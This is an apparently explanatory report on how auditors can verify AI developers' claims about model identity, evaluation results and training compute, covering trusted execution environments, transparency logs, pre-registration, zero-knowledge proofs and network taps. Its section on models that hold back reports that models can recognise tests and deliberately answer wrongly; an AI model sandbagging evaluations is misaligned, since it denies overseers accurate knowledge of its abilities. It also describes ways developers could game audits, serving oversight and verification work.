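Even when a developer names its model, it can be unclear which version was tested. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and cited a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The score was for an experimental version tuned for conversation, but Meta had published the weights of a different version. Its announcement used the word "experimental", but many readers thought the score was for the model they could download. When LMArena later added the downloadable version, it ranked far lower.

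If Meta had been required to publish a hash of the tested weights with the score, anyone who downloaded the model could easily have found that its weights were different. A statistical test would have needed hundreds of answers from each version, and its result could still have been disputed. The score may have been accurate for the experimental version.

### When an identity claim should lapse

Configuration drift occurs when a service gradually departs from the set-up an auditor examined, and it need not involve deception. Ox Alpha, for example, could take in 1,048,576 tokens as a preview and 1,310,720 as a finished product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

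A workable rule is that a change ends the claim only if it could alter the finding someone is relying on. Treating every change as grounds for a new audit would be expensive, and customers would soon learn to ignore the notices.

| Change | Effect on the claim | What A needs next |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | Lapses at once | A new test |
| Compressed copy | Lapses unless A has tested that copy | An attested conversion and a repeat of the test |
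| Routing some requests to another model | Lapses for those requests | The other model's identity and test results |
| New system prompt or filters | M is still in use, but findings about the whole service lapse | A test of the affected behaviour |
| New tool | M is still in use, but findings about its abilities may be too low | A test of M with the tool |
| New chips or serving software | Stands if the answers stay within an agreed tolerance | A comparison with the stored answers |

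A and D have to agree beforehand on the tolerance in the last row. Karvonen and colleagues found that one supposedly honest way of running a model differed from the others about as much as a deliberately less precise one did. They let users decide whether such a difference matters.

The claim can carry its own expiry conditions. D might sign the following:

> From 12 June, D answers every request for M with the weights whose hash is *h*, under the configuration whose hash is *c*. This claim ends on 12 September, or sooner if D changes *h* or *c*, or if any server answering those requests goes 24 hours without a valid attestation.

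The last condition ends the claim if the attestations stop. Without it, the claim would stay valid until somebody proved a change, so the developer would gain by not reporting one. The auditor would still need a complete list of the servers. A customer's software could check the date, the hashes and the latest attestation automatically before sending the model any work.

Statistical monitoring sometimes raises false alarms, so a failed test should not automatically lead the auditor to withdraw its claim that the audited model is in use. If the auditor ran an independent test every month, an honest developer would have a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in a year at the 5 percent significance level, and about an 11 percent chance at the 1 percent level. After a failure, the auditor should repeat the test with new questions and ask the developer for an explanation, and should withdraw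 the claim only if the difference from the audited model persists.

Urgent repairs need an exception. If D discovers that customers can get past a filter, it should fix the filter that day, but a rule that immediately cancelled its audit would give it a reason to wait. A could let D tighten a filter at once, provided D logs the new configuration and the claim is marked provisional until A has tested the change.

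## Checking that an evaluation result is real and complete

D's second claim is that M scored 12 percent on A's test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists three requirements for checking an evaluation: the auditor must know that it has the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the test must be effective. Even with the right model, D could have invented the score, reported a true score and left out nine others, or prepared M for the questions. Secure hardware is a good defence against an invented score. Defending against the other kinds of cheating requires disclosure rules and some statistics.

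### Attestable Audits step by step

Schnabl and colleagues' full protocol has eight steps, from the choice of a test to the customer's check of an answer.

1. A and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions. D does not see either.
2. A TEE starts up and attests to its software and a new public key. D and A check the attestation separately.
3. D and A each generate a random key, encrypt their files with it, and encrypt that key to the TEE's public key. D uploads M and A uploads the test. The encryption also exposes tampering, so the TEE rejects a file that someone has altered on the way.
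4. The TEE opens a sandbox and runs A's code on M. Without the sandbox, malicious code from either side could change the TEE's own software after everyone had checked its measurement.
5. A's code outputs a single figure, R. The TEE hashes M and the test, and the hardware signs a record that ties the hashes to R.
6. The TEE publishes the record in a transparency log and shuts down.
7. When the hospital wants to use M, a new TEE includes the log entry in its own attestation, so the hospital can read M's audit result before sending any data. The TEE runs M only if the hash matches.
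8. The hospital receives each answer with a signed record of M's hash, the question, the answer and R, and checks the record against the log.

According to the paper's text, the signature covers the result, R, but step 5 of the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes R separately. If somebody built the system exactly as listed, whoever controlled the connection to the log could change R from 20 percent to 12 percent without invalidating the signature. Adding R to the signed data fixes this.

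A and the regulator also have to decide at step 1 how to count cases such as unreadable answers and overlong questions. The prototype's score of 51.4 percent on a multiple-choice test rises to 57.4 percent if one leaves out the answers that the marking program could not read, which implies that about 50 of the 500 answers were unreadable. The prototype also skipped any question too long for the model. Someone who sees only R cannot tell which rule produced it, although the hash of the test code prevents A from changing the rule afterwards.

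### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits per weight on three tests of 500 prompts: multiple-choice questions, article summaries, and conversations that might provoke toxic answers. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second inside the TEE, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on an unprotected GPU.

Running the model in the TEE cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the cost of using unprotected ordinary processors relative to the graphics chip, and running the TEE on those processors multiplies the cost by a further 2.2. Most of that increase comes from having to rent a machine twice as expensive to get the same number of cores inside the TEE. The protection itself slowed the model by only about 10 percent.

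The prototype's running time and cost don't matter much for a short test. At 256 tokens per answer, A's 500 questions would take 19 hours and cost about $7.40. But if M processed a million tokens on each of 500 long tasks, the prototype would take more than eight years and cost about $29,000.

Protected graphics chips have since removed most of this obstacle. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. The model ran across eight protected NVIDIA chips, and the protection made ordinary answers take about 7 percent longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform and sells such services, but the figure is close to other measurements of the same technology.

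### Reusable workflows and agreement between organisations

*Attestable Audits* is designed for a particular set of parties, so a different arrangement would need a new protocol. *Cove* offers attested steps that auditors can combine into longer workflows. Its three examples are a service whose answers come with proof of the model's tested abilities, a confidential benchmark like the one in *Attestable Audits*, and a procedure by which two parties verify capabilities. *Cove* demonstrates the confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel processors, using an open platform called dstack.

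A flaw in dstack could affect every audit built on it, though a review of dstack could also benefit them all. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes such a review, in which two consultants spent just under three weeks on parts of the code.

Two organisations may take longer to agree on what to run than to run it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Each side kept its files on its own server and published a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock files to write the test code, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions. After both sides had reviewed and signed the code, the real files went to a protected graphics chip at Microsoft. The chip returned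 the result to the researcher and shut down.

The exchange took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other nearly 27 minutes preparing and approving the work. Some participants found the technical detail excessive and wanted something like the padlock in a web browser. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) likewise argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures as well as better infrastructure.

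According to Trask and colleagues, the model in this trial was GPT-2, which is small and public, and the test data was a five-row sample of a biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither had a real secret at stake. Later accounts have overstated it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, the Lawfare article on privacy-preserving checks, says the trial used private data and that the approach "could be applied at scale today."

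A 2026 pilot did involve real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The tests used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons and the Singapore institute. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. NIST has also announced a collaboration that will use OpenMined's PySyft software for evaluations.

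*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that Google ran on its own cloud. The developer therefore had custody of the machines, so the evaluators' secrets were exposed to the physical attacks that chip makers leave out of scope. That may be acceptable for an ordinary benchmark, but it would be a serious weakness if the questions were dangerous and the developer had a strong reason to read them.

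### Proof without trusted hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor would not have to trust a chip maker. For each question, the developer treats the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications and proves that the weights it committed to lead to the model's answer. The developer and auditor must also agree beforehand on the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words. Otherwise, the developer could keep generating answers until it got a wrong one and prove only that answer.

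D has to know the questions to produce the proof, so the method hides M from A but doesn't hide A's test from D unless D and A combine it with another technique.

The other is time. To illustrate a slowdown of several orders of magnitude, suppose M is small enough to answer A's 500 questions in about 11 minutes on one graphics chip. If proving took 1,000 times as long as answering, the proofs would take about a week. At 10,000 times, they would take more than ten weeks, and a larger model would take longer still.

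D could reduce the work by committing to all 500 answers and then proving only 50 that A picks at random. If D had falsified 40 of the 500, A's sample would miss all of them about 1.2 percent of the time. Sampling catches large frauds well, but if D had falsified only two answers, A would miss both about 81 percent of the time.

### Rerunning a sample

The simplest alternative is for the auditor to visit the developer, watch the model answer 50 of the questions again, and compare the scores with the transcript. This needs no cryptography and suits the lower assurance levels.

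If M's answers vary from run to run, some marks will change even when D is honest. If 5 percent of marks change, half in each direction, rerunning 50 questions would typically shift the number of correct answers by one or two. If D had turned 40 correct answers into wrong ones, the new run would have about four more correct answers than the transcript has on those questions, which is suspicious but might be chance. With 200 questions, A would expect about 16 more, against a typical honest shift of three, and could be confident of fraud.

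| Method | What A has to trust | Who can read the questions | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested run in a TEE | The chip maker, and whoever has custody of the machine | Nobody outside the TEE, if it is secure | Physical attacks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | D | Proving time |
| Supervised rerun | That D has loaded M and not another model | D, unless A controls the machine | Random variation, and D's chance to prepare |

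A could also combine these methods by using a TEE for the full test and rerunning 50 questions on a machine it brought itself. D would then have to deceive A in two different ways.

### When readers see different logs

Suppose M has taken A's test twice in a TEE, scoring 20 percent and then 12 percent, and both results have genuine signatures. D and the log's operator could show A a log with both results and show the hospital a log with only the 12 percent result. Neither would notice anything wrong, because each log is internally consistent.

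To make such a trick detectable, the operator has to summarise the log in a form that readers can compare. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, called the *root*, remains. The operator signs the root along with the number of entries. To show that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the operator needs to supply only 20 other hashes, which the reader combines with the entry's own hash to recompute the root.

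Changing, adding or omitting any entry changes the root. If A and the hospital have different signed roots for the same number of entries, they have proof that the operator cheated. If the hospital's log is longer than A's, the operator must use another short list of hashes to prove that the longer log begins with everything in A's. The operator could not do this if the longer log left out the 20 percent.

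A and the hospital may never speak to each other, however. A log can therefore use *witnesses*, independent organisations that each remember the last root they saw, check that the new one extends it, and add their own signatures. The hospital's software accepts a root only if enough of them have signed. If there are *n* witnesses and the software requires *q* signatures, then for two conflicting roots to pass, at least

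2*q* − *n*

witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. If the software requires four signatures, at least three must be dishonest, but the log will stop working whenever two witnesses are offline. Schnabl and colleagues use a transparency log without specifying witnesses, so anyone who builds their system has to add them or find another way for readers to compare roots.

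### The lowest of ten runs

Even an honest log contains only what somebody submits, so D could still run A's test ten times and publish the lowest score. How much it gains depends on the standard error of a single score, which is the typical size of the chance variation. If M has an independent 12 percent chance of getting each question right, the standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) ≈ 0.0145,

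or about 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of ten results from a bell-shaped distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean. D's best result would therefore average

12 − 1.54 × 1.45 ≈ 9.8 percent.

The lowest score would average 11.2 percent with two runs and 8.4 percent with a hundred. This reduction matters most near a threshold. If D may sell M only when the score is below 10 percent, a single run has about a 7 percent chance of passing. With ten runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 50 percent.

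Repeating the same questions usually helps D less than this, because M may consistently get some questions right and others wrong. If M always gets 40 questions right, gets another 40 right half the time and never gets the rest right, its average is still 12 percent, but the lowest of ten runs averages about 11 percent. D would probably gain more by varying the set-up, for example by trying ten system prompts or ten checkpoints and reporting the lowest score.

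Developers have done this kind of selection with ordinary benchmarks, where they want a high score. Some companies tested unpublished models privately on the LMArena leaderboard and reported only some of the scores. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Readers can rarely tell from public reports whether a company has withheld or softened unfavourable findings.

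### Registering runs in advance

Medical researchers face the same temptation to publish only favourable trials, and many journals now refuse to publish a clinical trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling patients. Similarly, D and A could post an entry to the log before each test, with the hashes of M, the test and the settings, along with the number of runs, the rule for combining their results, and a deadline. The TEE could check for this entry and run the test only if it exists.

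Every registered run then needs a recorded outcome, even if it is only a note that the machine crashed. If D cuts the power when a run seems to be going badly, the log will contain a registration with no result, and A can report, for example, that nine of ten runs finished. A should also repeat the missing run with its own staff present, because otherwise D could still select among runs by cancelling some of them.

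Registration also gives both sides a reason to want repeated runs. If they agree to report the average of ten independent runs, the standard error falls from 1.45 points to about 0.46, so a single lucky or unlucky run has little effect on D's reported score.

A can't use registration to detect runs on machines it doesn't know about, but keeping the questions secret helps. If the questions are readable only on A's computers and inside the TEE, D can run the test only in the TEE, so registration covers every run. D could still practise on its own questions, but it would be selecting for a low score on a different test.

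D could also openly register ten versions of M and sell the one that scored lowest. If all ten were equally capable, that version's score of 9.8 percent would be due to luck, and it would average 12 percent in a second test. A should therefore test the chosen version again with new questions and ignore the score that led D to choose it.

### Questions the developer has seen

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how doubts about a result can arise even if nobody has cheated. The research organisation Epoch AI built it and kept most of the problems private. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out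 set, and that it should have told the contributing mathematicians sooner. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

No public evidence showed that OpenAI had broken this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. An attested run would not have helped, because it would have shown that o3 gave those answers but not what OpenAI had done with the problems beforehand. If readers had been told who paid for the test and who had seen it, they could at least have decided how much weight to give the score. A and D could put both facts in the registration entry.

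Protection is stronger if D publishes M's hash before A writes the questions. But writing new questions for every audit is expensive, so A might reuse an old test and add some new questions as a check. Suppose that D has trained M to fail the 500 old questions, and M scores 12 percent on them but 20 percent on the new ones. With 100 new questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points, so the 8-point gap could still be due to chance. With 500 new questions, the standard error is 2.3 points, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. If A adds only a few new questions, it may therefore miss serious contamination. A must also check that the new questions are no easier than the old ones, for example by giving both sets to a model that has seen neither.

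D can prepare M for an evaluation without knowing the exact questions. If D knows that A always asks about the same 20 chemicals, it can train M to give poor answers about those chemicals without changing its answers about others. So A needs to vary the subjects of its questions as well as their wording.

### Models that hold back

M may also score below its ability without D doing anything to cause it. Researchers have found that current models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some mention this in their written reasoning. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily answer differently, but in experiments, models have given wrong answers on purpose when their instructions or training gave them a reason to. It is less clear how often models do this outside such experiments.

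Attestation can't detect deliberate underperformance because it covers only the software, the inputs and the outputs. If a model answers a question incorrectly, the signed record is the same whether the model couldn't work out the right answer or worked it out and gave a wrong one anyway. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help much either, since the model has to read them and can often recognise a test from its style.

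A can sometimes tell from the answers that a model is deliberately doing badly. If every question has eight options, a model that got only 20 of the 500 right would be nearly six standard deviations below the expected score for random guessing, which is hardly possible unless it knew many of the answers and avoided them. This check would miss a model that deliberately guessed at random. A can also disguise test questions as ordinary work and see whether M does better. This is hard to do convincingly for dangerous subjects, because few ordinary customers ask about them.

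A can also look for evidence in M's internal calculations. Pour Demain's tests on GLM-5.1 included vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out the values inside a model as each layer runs. With such a tool, A might find that M represents the correct answer internally before giving a wrong one, or might alter the internal values and see whether the score rises. The meaning of such signals is still open to dispute. D has reason to limit what leaves the TEE because the internal values could reveal something about M's design. Pour Demain's architecture therefore restricts and monitors exports.

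McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the TEE added 33 to 38 percent to the running time when vllm-lens was on. A graphics chip normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, but vllm-lens needs the processor to issue them one at a time, and the TEE encrypts every exchange between the processor and the chip. In one set of measurements, issuing instructions one at a time made the model about three and a half times slower even without the TEE. A could therefore use vllm-lens on a sample of questions and run the rest at normal speed.

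A can also fine-tune a copy of M on the correct answers to 100 of the questions and test it on the other 400. If the score jumped from 12 to 45 percent after so little training, the copy probably had much of the knowledge before training. But the training could have taught it something new, so A should give the same training to a similar model that it believes lacks the knowledge. If that model barely improved, A would have good reason to think that M had been holding back. The procedure can run inside the TEE, so A could publish an attested score for M after training beside the original 12 percent.

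## Checking a declaration of computing use

D's first claim is that it trained M with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The training ended before A arrived and took place on machines that A may never have seen. A also needs to know what else those machines did, because D could describe M's training correctly but leave out another run of the same size. A useful declaration therefore lists every large block of work in a period, with its operations, chips, dates and purpose.

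### What depends on the number

Several laws use the number of operations in training as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A much lower figure, 10²³, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set thresholds of 10²⁶. M, at 3 × 10²⁵, is above both European figures and below the American ones.

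Companies that modify M may also need the figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For M, that would be 10²⁵ operations. A company that cannot find out or estimate M's figure has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it could become a provider after using much less compute.

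The European threshold may change. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). LexisNexis described an internal note that listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). D's declaration should therefore give the number of operations, not just which side of a threshold M is on.

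### Two estimates of one run

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways of estimating training compute in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. The first starts from the model and its data. For a large language model that uses all its weights on every token, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D, in this formula only, is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. If M has 500 billion weights and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, then

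6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵.

The second estimate starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips reached. Suppose the developer's logs show 10,000 chips running for 87 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a utilisation of 40 percent. This also gives 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

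If the logs showed 13,000 chips, the second estimate would be 3.9 × 10²⁵. In that case, either utilisation was nearer 31 percent, or training used more data or a larger model than D declared, and A can ask D which. Agreement between the estimates is reassuring only if some of the inputs come from outside D, because D could easily write two sets of records that match.

Utilisation, U, is usually the weakest input. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission takes a figure of 370,000 chip-hours from a model's published description, assumes 50 percent utilisation, and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At 35 percent, the result would be 30 percent lower.

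Under the guidelines, a provider's estimate should, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If D reports 3 × 10²⁵, the true value could be between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²⁵, a range entirely above the European threshold. But a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold but within the permitted error. Providers also have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which A can check in borderline cases.

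The legal total can also be larger than either formula suggests, because it covers most of the computing that contributed to the model's abilities. If D used another model to generate private training data, it must count the computing used to generate all of that data, including what it discarded. Suppose 1 trillion of M's 10 trillion training tokens came from another model with 500 billion weights, and D kept one in five of the tokens that model generated. Generating 5 trillion tokens at two operations per weight per token takes another 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so M's total would be 3.5 × 10²⁵.

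The guidelines don't count computing used for safety tests, failed experiments, training a larger model whose answers M learned from, or generating publicly accessible synthetic data. These exclusions are reasonable for classifying M, but A can't use them when accounting for D's chips, because a chip that runs failed experiments for a week is still in use all that week.

### From one run to the whole fleet

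Suppose D owns 100,000 chips of the same kind and runs them at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. They deliver

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

D declares 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations for everything the fleet did in that time, including M's training, customers' requests and research. That leaves about 3 × 10²⁵ unaccounted for, as much as M's training used. A 10 percent gap in the accounts could therefore hide the training of a second model on M's scale, which would be three times the European threshold.

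The gap may have an innocent explanation. If the real utilisation was 36 percent, the fleet delivered 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations and nothing is missing. But D could offer that explanation even if it were false, and A could not refute it without its own measurements. The guidelines allow a 30 percent error for a single model. The same percentage error across the whole fleet would be enough to conceal eight runs at the European threshold.

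A can reduce its dependence on U by counting chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the entries, and the centre has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. D's fleet had 216 million chip-hours in the 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 7 million of them, or 3.2 percent, at 40 percent utilisation, and 2.1 percent at 60 percent utilisation. Many chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, and the European rules count every operation the same regardless of precision, so the share could fall to about 1 percent. To rule out such a run, A would have to account for nearly 99 percent of the fleet's time.

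The American thresholds are easier to check. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a third of the fleet for all 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, so a gap of 10 percent is too small to hide it. But training can stop and resume from a checkpoint, so a run could be spread over several quarters. The same gap in four successive quarters would total about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so A should carry unexplained chip-hours forward rather than write them off each quarter.

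### Rerunning parts of a declared run

The auditor can check the declared work by repeating some of it. While the model is training, the developer saves checkpoints and divides the run into segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. For every segment, the developer commits to both checkpoints, the training data, the code and the settings. The auditor then picks segments at random. For each one, a verifier loads the first checkpoint, runs the recorded code on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

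If 5 percent of the segments are false, the chance that 60 random checks miss them all is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

This holds however long the run was, because the number of checks depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the total number of segments. Checking shorter segments therefore takes less computing. With 10,000 segments, 60 checks repeat only 0.6 percent of M's training, or about half a day's work for the original 10,000 chips. But shorter segments mean more checkpoints to store. If the training program keeps about 14 bytes for each weight, one checkpoint of M takes up 7 terabytes, and 10,000 take up 70,000 terabytes.

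To check the whole fleet, A should sample blocks from all the declared work, with each block's chance of selection proportional to its operations. A run of 10²⁵ operations would be about 3.6 percent of the 2.8 × 10²⁶ that D declared. If D had disguised such a run as something else, A would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry in 83 checks, assuming a check always detects a false segment. If a check detected only four in five false segments, A would need about 104 checks.

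If M's training started from random weights, D should be able to recreate the first checkpoint from a recorded seed. If it can't, D might have started from an existing model. Every segment would then pass even if the declaration left out the computing that went into that model, which the Commission's guidelines require D to count.

Rerunning a segment also doesn't show when the chips did the work or how many of them it took. D could overstate how many chips a genuine run used, leaving the others free for something else. The details of the arithmetic can help, because the exact rounding depends on how D divided the work among its chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests using such details to work out how busy the chips must have been. Commitments that A received during the run would prevent D from passing off last year's training as this quarter's.

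### How close is close enough?

The rounding differences that complicate reruns of a model's answers matter even more when A reruns the model's training, because each training step builds on the one before and small differences can grow. A can accept any result within an agreed distance of the recorded checkpoint. The parties can set that distance by repeating honest segments on several kinds of chip and measuring how far the results differ. Starting each rerun from a recorded checkpoint keeps the differences from building up over the whole run.

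A tolerance wide enough to avoid false accusations would let some false segments through. The alternative is to record enough detail to repeat the computation exactly. The system overview lists the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was split among chips and how many requests were processed together. With this information, a verifier can imitate the original order of additions even on different hardware. The overview's author, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has demonstrated this for the answers of a model with 4 billion weights. The program was a proof of concept that Cankaya did not optimise for speed, and M is more than a hundred times larger than the model used in the demonstration.

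Somebody also has to provide the computers for the rerun, and those computers will hold M's weights and training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for a data centre that both sides trust, which it describes as hard to achieve. Cankaya's design reduces what each side has to trust. A small, simple device belonging to the verifier gives an ordinary AI chip the recorded inputs but not the result that D claimed, so a compromised chip could not copy that result. The device then compares the chip's output with D's claim.

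### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let D show that a segment was genuine without revealing M's weights. Published systems mostly prove that a finished model produced an answer, which takes much less computation than training. The system overview cites one, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Such a chip can do the pass, about 5 × 10¹³ operations, in less than half a second, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

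If proofs of training had the same overhead, proving all of M's training would take 20 million chips for 87 days. Sampling reduces this, but not enough if the segments are long. Proving 60 of 10,000 segments would take 12 times as much computing as training M did. If D divided the run into a million single steps and proved 60 of those, the proofs would take about 12 percent as much computing as the training. D wouldn't have to store a million checkpoints, since it could recreate the chosen ones from the nearest checkpoint it had kept, if its reruns were exact.

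These figures are only illustrative. The overhead may be smaller for larger models, because zkLLM's proving time grew more slowly than model size in its tests. But training involves extra steps that zkLLM does not prove. Current proof systems also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, and reproducing the exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem.

Proofs are closer to practical use for checking customers' requests. The system overview calculates that 100 chips from a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If none of the proofs failed, A could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules.

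### Work that nobody declared

Reruns and proofs start from D's records, so they can't detect a run missing from those records, however many checks A makes. To check that no run is missing, A has to work out what D's chips could have computed and subtract everything that has an explanation.

Checking starts with an inventory of chips. About 3,200 chips can complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, so A's count has to be accurate to within 3 percent of D's fleet. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to see whether any leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and a single run can be spread over many sites. Harack and colleagues assume that spreading training over distant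 sites will reduce efficiency only slightly, so that even small data centres would need monitoring.

Auditors could also check a chip's location by timing its signed replies to servers in known places. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal can't travel more than about 150 kilometres and back in a millisecond. The method reveals only a rough location, and no inspector has to enter the building. But it needs new or modified chips, and anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

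Rented chips need a different check. A can ask cloud companies to confirm directly how many chip-hours D bought, as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a client's balance. This works only for companies A knows about, and only if D rented under a name A can connect to D.

Power records can test some of D's explanations. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy, so the whole fleet draws 140 megawatts when every chip is busy. If D says that a tenth of its chips stood idle, a constant 140 megawatts would contradict that, because consumption should have been noticeably lower. If D says instead that those chips were answering customers' requests, power records can't confirm it, because training and answering requests both use a lot of power. More detailed readings of power, memory and temperature can help distinguish training from ordinary use, but *Mechanisms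 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects this to be difficult when a government is trying to disguise the work. It would be easier if the verifier could briefly see the code and collect correctly labelled examples.

A could also rely on slow external connections to make a large training run impractical. The same report gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links only inside the group. The slow links can carry the text of questions and answers, but not the constant exchange of updates that training across many groups requires. A would have to inspect the cables but not see any code. D could no longer use those chips for large training runs of its own.

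### Taps on the network

Cankaya's system, described in a 2026 working draft, is meant to show what declared machines are doing without letting the verifier read their data. Most of it would work the same way for A and D as for two rival states.

Network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The tap has no reprogrammable software and doesn't interpret what it copies. A glass splitter in the tap's outgoing fibre gives the developer an identical copy of the signal, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The developer stores the original traffic and lists what each stretch of it was for.

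The evaluation happens later, in a separate building. A picks some hashes at random, and D has to enter the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers there. At least three separate systems check it, one trusted by D, one by A and one by a third party. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, reruns the work that D says produced it, and checks whether that work was allowed. They release a short verdict only if they all agree.

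If D can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different result, D may have lied or something may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the three systems disagree, in which case no verdict is sent out of the room. The parties need to agree on the procedure in advance, because a mismatch looks the same whether it came from fraud or from a random memory error. They also need to limit the number of faults, because a compromised device could cause one deliberately, and each fault can pass one bit of secret information to A.

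The size of the tapped group limits how much computing a run can do within it. For answering customers' requests, Cankaya proposes groups of a few hundred chips. At the speeds in the example, 300 chips deliver about 9 × 10²³ operations in 90 days and would need more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁵. A run too large for one group would have to send updates between groups, through the taps. D might try to avoid the taps by using radio signals or the power lines. The design aims to hold such channels below about a thousand bits a second, not to block them completely. At that speed, sending a single uncompressed update for M's 500 billion weights would take around 250 years.

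Legitimate training is harder to monitor because either the tapped group must be as large as the whole training cluster, or the taps must sample the extremely fast links between chips. Engineers are still testing whether such sampling is feasible. The taps would also give A no information about chips outside the declared sites.

To supplement the taps, A can fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at short notice. If the machine answers quickly and correctly, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips, and hours for its disks. Nobody had yet shown that such a test could reliably tell whether data was in one server's memory or in the server next to it, so D might be able to pass by storing some of the random data on a neighbouring server.

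Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the equipment below 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 percent. The estimate for the taps depends on how much traffic real data centres carry, which is not publicly known.

### People who know

A hidden run needs people to plan it, prepare the data and repair the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and they can cover undeclared data centres as well as declared ones. If 20 people knew about a run and each independently had a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 64 percent.

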